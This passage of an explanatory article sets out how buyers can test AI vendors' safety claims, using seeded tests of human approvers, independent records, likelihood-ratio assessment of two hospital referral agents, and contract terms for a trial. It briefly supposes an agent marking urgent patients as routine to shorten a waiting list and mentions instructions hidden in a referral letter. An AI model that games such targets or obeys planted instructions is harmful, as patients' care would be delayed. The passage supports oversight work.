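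Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on AI vendors. The retailer can still check whether the documentation describes a version the vendor retired months ago, and whether anyone answers messages sent to the vendor's address for reporting security problems. These checks are easy, but they provide only hints.

The Californian inspections also differed from Responsible Care in surprise and enforcement. A member of the chemical association knew when its assessment was due and wrote the assessment itself, while a Californian employer could not know whether the agency would draw its name. Surprise matters because a business that can predict an inspection may follow the rules only when it expects one (Makofske, 2021, *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*). Levine and colleagues did not measure how much of the benefit came from surprise.

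Inspectors could also impose penalties, while the association mostly offered help to members that fell behind. King and Lenox cite the nuclear power industry's own safety body as a more successful scheme. It twice passed its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that effective programmes draw on the power of campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and also need clear and impartial checks.

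### Five checks on one control

The retailer can use this evidence to find out whether the vendor's human approvals are real.

The retailer could begin by tracing findings to decisions. The vendor should be able to list every refund its approvers rejected last quarter. The retailer picks five at random and asks what happened next: whether the payment stopped, whether anyone worked out why the agent had proposed it, and whether the agent's instructions changed. The retailer has to choose the cases because almost any vendor can find one that it handled well. If only half of all rejections led to a change, the chance that all five did would be about 3%. Outsiders can occasionally trace findings to decisions at a large developer. For instance, OpenAI adopted most of METR's urgent recommendations on gpt-oss, so a reader can match specific criticisms to the changes that followed.

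Next, the retailer asks for a seeded test and slips 40 wrongful refunds into the approval queue on days the vendor doesn't know about. Suppose the approvers reject three of them, or 7.5%. That is poor, and if they also reject 7% of ordinary requests, they can barely tell good refunds from bad. Some of the planted requests should be convincing enough to fool the agent, since those would also fool even a careful approver who sees only the agent's summaries.

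The retailer should then look for records that the vendor doesn't control. The retailer's payment processor records when the agent requested each refund and when the approval arrived. If half of the approvals took less than three seconds, the approvers weren't reading those conversations, even if the vendor's records show that they were trained. For a large developer, the independent record may be the public internet, where researchers found the agents' edits to the German wiki.

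A working control also tends to cause delays or expense, so the retailer should look for evidence that the vendor has accepted them. The vendor has to pay people to approve refunds, and customers have to wait for their decisions. In the holiday rush, the vendor must pay for overtime, let the queue grow or start approving refunds unread. If refunds above $50 are as quick in December as in March and the vendor hired nobody, the retailer should ask how. OpenAI accepted a disruption of this kind when it paused some of its training in August 2026. Spending doesn't prove that a control works, though, because even 20 careful approvers could make bad decisions if the agent's summaries mislead them.

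The last check is to ask what result would have counted as failure. If the vendor would take a low rejection rate as proof that its agent is accurate and a high one as proof that its approvers are vigilant, no rate could count as failure. A better answer would be a rule the vendor wrote down beforehand, such as returning the agent's limit to $50 if approvers miss more than a tenth of planted refunds. Google DeepMind removed a test of this kind from its safety framework when it dropped its example of doubling the rate of AI progress.

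A small retailer may not be able to insist on all of these checks. But it can ask the vendor about costs and failure, and it already has the payment processor's records. The vendor may reasonably refuse to open its rejection files, which contain other customers' data, but it has less excuse for refusing a seeded test on the retailer's own account. If the vendor passes these checks, the retailer has good evidence that the approvals work, but almost none about the vendor's other controls.

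### What a public promise is still worth

Outsiders still have reason to pay some attention to displays, despite the record of Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the companies that hadn't joined, which improved faster after it began. They also mention a study of 16 facilities in which Responsible Care had the most influence where a company already had some environmental programme. A published rule probably helps people who already want to act on it. For example, a safety engineer who asks to delay a product has a stronger case if it fails a test that the company has told the public it must pass.

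Public claims can also create legal liability. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners, of making false claims about how well the scanners distinguished weapons from harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The law also protects staff responsible for managing such risks if they report violations.

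But displaying a control can protect a company as well as expose it. King and Lenox note that a chemical company accused of causing damage could cite its membership in an industry self-regulation program to argue that it had followed accepted practice and was not negligent. An AI developer could use a safety framework or a certificate in the same way after an accident.

Enforcement in 2026 is only weak evidence that liability keeps AI companies honest about safety. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards. That allegation is more about OpenAI's conduct than its statements, and the court has not yet decided the case. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size. And a prosecutor can't easily prove that a company broke a promise to "strongly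 consider" something, so the threat of liability may encourage vaguer promises.

The retailer has more legal recourse than the public because it has a contract with the vendor. A promise to "keep humans in the loop" would be hard to enforce, but the vendor could promise that a person will read the customer's own messages before approving any refund above $50, that the retailer may test this without warning, and that the vendor will repay the retailer for any wrongful refund approved without that review.

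## A worked assessment of two AI products

A buyer usually has to make one decision from several pieces of evidence about each product. Suppose a hospital group is choosing between two AI agents to handle referrals, the letters in which family doctors ask for a specialist to see a patient. The agent would read each letter, judge how urgent it is and book an appointment. Both vendors build on another company's language model, and neither will let the group inspect it.

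The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry coalition, wrote the *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) for healthcare buyers. The guide sorts AI products into four classes by the harm a failure could cause. AI-driven triage falls into the second-highest class, "High", because errors could affect several patients.

### The outcome to avoid and the tolerable rate

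Clymer and colleagues recommend specifying unacceptable outcomes early in a safety case and setting lower probability limits for worse ones. The hospital group's managers choose two outcomes. One is a delay of more than two weeks to an urgent referral, such as a suspected cancer. The group receives 24,000 urgent referrals a year, and its clerks delay about 24 of them that long. The managers will accept at most 12 such delays a year from an agent, or 1 in 2,000 referrals. The other is a mass failure, in which the agent mishandles 100 or more urgent referrals before anyone notices. The managers will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of that in a year.

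For the calculation, an agent is "safe" if it keeps delays within 1 in 2,000. If the group is 78% confident that an agent is safe, it sees a 22% chance that delays will exceed that rate. It doesn't expect 22% of referrals to go wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of confidence to that of a weather forecaster who predicts sun with 95% confidence because such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20.

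The managers also decide in advance how confident they need to be. Having clinicians check every referral would cost $300,000 a year, and the managers value the harm from an unchecked, unsafe agent at $3 million a year, so checking is worth the money if the agent has at least a 10% chance of being unsafe. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) uses the same rule to decide when a person should review a doubtful answer. A supervised trial would cost $140,000, and an agent that proved safe would save $200,000 over the contract, so a trial is worth the money if the agent has at least a 70% chance of being safe.

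### What each vendor shows

The table gives each item a likelihood ratio for the question of delays. All the ratios are illustrative.

| Item | Vendor A | Vendor B | Illustrative ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | 1.1 | Easy to publish, and often about the underlying model |
| Security certificate | Yes | Yes | 1.2 | Some evidence of orderly procedures, little about judging urgency |
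| Published seeded-test results | Yes | No | 2.5 | The agent could have failed, but the vendor chose the cases |
| Recorded refusal | Yes | No | 2 | The vendor held back a version for six weeks and lost sales |
| Incidents disclosed with causes | Yes | No | 1.5 | Someone noticed and investigated, but the vendor chose what to disclose |
| Paid evaluation with redactions | Yes | Yes | 1.3 | Specialists tested the agent, but the vendor paid them and cut parts of the report |

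The low ratio for a framework reflects what vendors normally publish. Staufer and colleagues found that 15 of 30 widely used agents referred to a safety framework, and that nearly all of them relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the language model while disclosing little about the agent built on it, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. If the hospital group's two vendors use the same model, they may be citing the same framework.

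If the items are independent, the group can multiply their ratios:

Vendor A: 1.1 × 1.2 × 2.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.3 ≈ 12.9

Vendor B: 1.1 × 1.2 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7

If the group starts from even odds, this makes it 93% confident in Vendor A's agent and 63% confident in Vendor B's. On these figures, A's agent could work without clinicians checking it, while B's would not even justify a trial.

If we give Vendor B's silence about test results an illustrative likelihood ratio of about 0.8, the estimate for B falls from 63% to 58%. It would fall further if B refused to share the results in confidence.

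The three items the two vendors have in common don't affect the comparison. A is ahead because of its test results, its refusal and its incident reports, so the group should examine those three most closely.

### Correcting for a common source

Vendor A's 93% depends on the six items being independent, and they aren't. Vendor A's safety team wrote the framework, ran the seeded test, recommended the refusal, investigated the incidents and briefed the outside evaluator. The refusal also concerned a version that had failed the seeded test, so a judge who has already read the test results might give the refusal a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2. That change alone reduces the total to 8.4 and the group's confidence to 89%, just below the level at which it could stop checking.

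*Measuring evidential phenomena for complex reasoning patterns about a mass of evidence* (Juchli, Taroni and Aitken, 2025) uses invented figures for pregnancy tests on cows to show how much a common source can matter. A urine test and a blood test detect the same hormone, and each has a likelihood ratio of about 50. Multiplying them would give about 2,450, but their combined ratio is only 98. Both tests show only that the hormone is present, which has a ratio of 99, so further hormone tests could never raise the total above 99. A scan detects the fetus instead, so its ratio of 99 counts in full and raises the total to about 9,700.

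Vendor A's documents may similarly all be evidence of one thing, that its safety team is careful. Suppose careful teams built 80% of safe agents and 20% of unsafe ones. Proof that A's team was careful would then have a likelihood ratio of only 4. Starting from even odds, the group could become at most 80% confident that A's agent is safe, however much evidence of the team's care it read.

The group can make a rough correction by halving the total weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Halving a logarithm is the same as taking a square root:

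√12.9 ≈ 3.6

This makes the group 78% confident in Vendor A's agent, which is enough for a trial but not for use without checks. The same correction lowers the group's confidence in Vendor B from 63% to 57%.

Halving may look harsh, but it doesn't take much overlap to justify it. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If n equally accurate sources have normally distributed errors with correlation r, they are worth

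n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent sources. Six sources with a correlation of only 0.2 are therefore worth three. The formula is only a rough guide for Vendor A, whose six items differ in strength.

Halving remains a rule of thumb. Tammet and colleagues find that it is exactly right for two reports that repeat the same evidence. In their simulation of two reports that shared half their evidence, the best factor was about 0.6. That factor still left some error, because the right correction differed from case to case.

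*Honey authenticity*, a paper on reporting laboratory tests of honey, describes the more cautious option of counting only one of two strongly correlated findings. If the group counted only Vendor A's strongest item, the seeded test, it would be 71% confident. Vendor A would still qualify for a trial, so the group can decide to run one without settling on the exact correction.

### How the starting odds change the decision

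The group needs to settle its starting odds. Its finance director proposes a 1 in 4 chance that each agent is safe, because only two of the group's last eight clinical software projects met their safety targets. Eight projects are a small sample, and none involved an AI agent, but the group has no better record.

| Starting chance that the agent is safe | A, if independent | A, corrected | B, if independent | B, corrected |
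|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% | 78% | 63% | 57% |
| 1 in 4 | 81% | 54% | 36% | 30% |

Vendor A stays ahead because lower starting odds reduce both vendors' final odds by the same factor. The order could change only if the group had a reason to start the two vendors at different odds, for instance because B's agent had already worked well at a similar hospital.

The decision changes, because at 54% Vendor A no longer qualifies for a trial. With the corrected ratio of 3.6, the group should run a trial only if it thinks the starting chance is above about 39%. The managers and the finance director disagree about whether it is, and arguing about past projects is unlikely to settle that, so the group should look for more evidence.

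### The next evidence to request

The group needs the equivalent of the scan, a test of the agent that the vendor did not design. It would learn little from another document by Vendor A's safety team. The group's clinicians could take 200 old referral letters for which they know how urgent the case turned out to be, remove the patients' details and mix the letters into each agent's work without warning. They should include difficult letters, such as one that mentions a worrying symptom only in the last line.

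Suppose, for illustration, that a pass has a ratio of 4 and a failure has a ratio of 0.47. If the group started from even odds and corrected for common sources, a pass would raise its confidence in Vendor A from 78% to 93%, and a failure would lower it to 63%. The test could therefore move A above the level for dropping the checks or below the level for a trial. If the group started from 1 in 4, a pass would raise its confidence in A from 54% to 83%, so the finance director would also have reason to support a trial.

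If Vendor B's agent passed the same test, the group would be 84% confident in it, compared with 78% for A's agent before it is tested. B may have a good product but few people to publicize it. If testing a second agent costs a few thousand dollars, the group should test both before rejecting either.

The group could also ask Vendor A's evaluator whether the redactions changed its conclusion. A plain "no" would slightly raise the evaluation's ratio, and a refusal to answer would lower it.

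### What none of the evidence covers

None of this evidence shows what either agent would do in a rare, high-stakes situation. During a bad winter, managers might tell an agent to shorten the waiting list, and it might mark urgent patients as routine to do so. A cyberattack might cut it off from the patient records, or someone might hide instructions in a letter. Clymer and colleagues use the term "black swans" for inputs too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to cause a disaster in use.

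An agent that would fail in such a situation could have produced all six of Vendor A's items as easily as one that would not, so each item has a ratio of about 1 for this question. Subtracting ten points from both scores to allow for such a failure would be arbitrary, and it wouldn't protect any patients if the group went on to use the agent in the same way.

Limits on use protect patients even when nobody can estimate the probability of a failure. The group could let the agent raise the urgency a family doctor requested but never lower it, and allow only a person to close a referral. If the records system fails, clerks take over. Each evening, a separate program compares the letters received with the appointments booked. The group receives about 66 urgent referrals a day, so a reliable daily check would normally catch a failure to book appointments before it affected 100 patients.

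Limits can also change how dangerous the product is. In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's scheme, a system whose outputs people always review can be of only "Medium" impact, while a fully automated clinical pathway is "Critical". So the same agent could fall into either class, depending on what the hospital allows it to do. A year of accurate routine bookings would be a good reason to check fewer of them, but not to let the agent close referrals by itself.

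### Terms for a supervised trial

Suppose both agents take the test and only Vendor A's passes. The group decides to begin with a trial anyway, because its 93% depends partly on ratios that nobody has measured. The Health Sector Coordinating Council offers sample contract wording that covers much of what the group needs.

| Term | What the sample wording provides | What the group should add |
|---|---|---|
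| Narrow scope | Use for a named purpose in named departments | The agent may not lower a patient's urgency or close a referral |
| Trial period | A pilot before full use | The hospital group decides whether the pilot succeeded |
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of planned updates, a trial in a test environment, and a right to delay or reject them | The same rights when the underlying model changes |
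| Seeded tests | Audits on 30 days' notice | Tests at any time without warning |
| Withdrawal | Termination for a breach that the vendor has not fixed after 30 days' notice | A right to suspend the agent immediately |

The additions matter because ordinary software contracts are written for slower and more visible problems. An audit that requires 30 days' notice to the vendor can't replace a right to run seeded tests. Thirty days is also far too long to leave an agent running after it starts misplacing cancer referrals. The sample clause on pilots requires the vendor's written approval for full use, although the hospital's patients would bear the risk.

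The right to reject an update may be worth less than it seems, because Vendor A may be unable to keep running the old version if the company behind the language model retires it. In that case, the contract should let the group leave without a penalty and take its data with it.

A three-month trial would cover about 6,000 urgent referrals. Clinicians would check every one and correct the agent's mistakes before they harmed patients. If the agent made no mistakes that would have caused a long delay, the group could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the true rate of such mistakes was no higher than 1 in 2,000. For this to hold, Vendor A would have to keep the same version throughout the trial, apart from urgent security fixes.

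An acceptable agent could still make a few such mistakes. At a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000, it would make three on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. The contract could therefore let the group withdraw if the count reaches eight, and the group could extend the trial if the count is between one and seven. The group should also keep planting letters, since tired clinicians may miss some of the agent's mistakes, which would make the count too low.

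### Whether invented numbers help

A sceptic could object that the group made up six numbers and multiplied them to get a percentage that looks like a measurement. Nobody has counted how often safe and unsafe vendors refuse a release, so no data supports a ratio of 2. A board member who sees "78%" on a slide may take it more seriously than the people who calculated it do.

Barrett and colleagues tried to put probabilities on part of a safety case about cyberattacks. They found the numbers hard to justify but concluded that producing them could improve the case, partly by showing developers which doubts mattered most. They also had language models play a panel of experts so that other people could repeat the estimates, which makes the estimates easier to examine but not necessarily correct.

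The hospital group can get a similar benefit if its assessors write down their ratios separately before comparing them. Suppose one assessor gives Vendor A's refusal a ratio of 1.1 and another gives it 4. The corrected result before the group's own test would be 73% or 84%. Either figure justifies a trial, so they don't need to resolve that disagreement, but their disagreement about the starting odds does affect the decision. If they had written only that A's evidence was "fairly strong", they might have spent the meeting arguing about the refusal.

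The numbers are therefore useful for finding the disagreements that matter, but the sceptic is right about the slide. The board should see the recommendation, the range of results and the assumptions that would change the decision.

A safety case is more demanding because its writer has to identify the ways an unacceptable outcome could happen and argue that each is sufficiently unlikely. The group could reach 93% by multiplying without anyone having thought about instructions hidden in a letter, but anyone writing a competent safety case would have to explain what stops them.

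Doubt also accumulates differently in a safety case than in a calculation with likelihood ratios. In the part of a safety case that Barrett and colleagues studied, seven components all had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993^7 ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. Separate lines of argument for the same claim might reduce the confidence needed in each component. With likelihood ratios, every favourable item raises the total, so a vendor can reach an impressive figure by supplying many weak documents.

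But a full safety case needs information about the underlying model that Vendor A may not have, and its author can overlook a threat without the reader noticing. Clymer and colleagues recommend that a separate team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. The group could ask Vendor A for a short safety case on the single claim that no letter can make the agent change another patient's referral. The group's own security staff could write the risk case.
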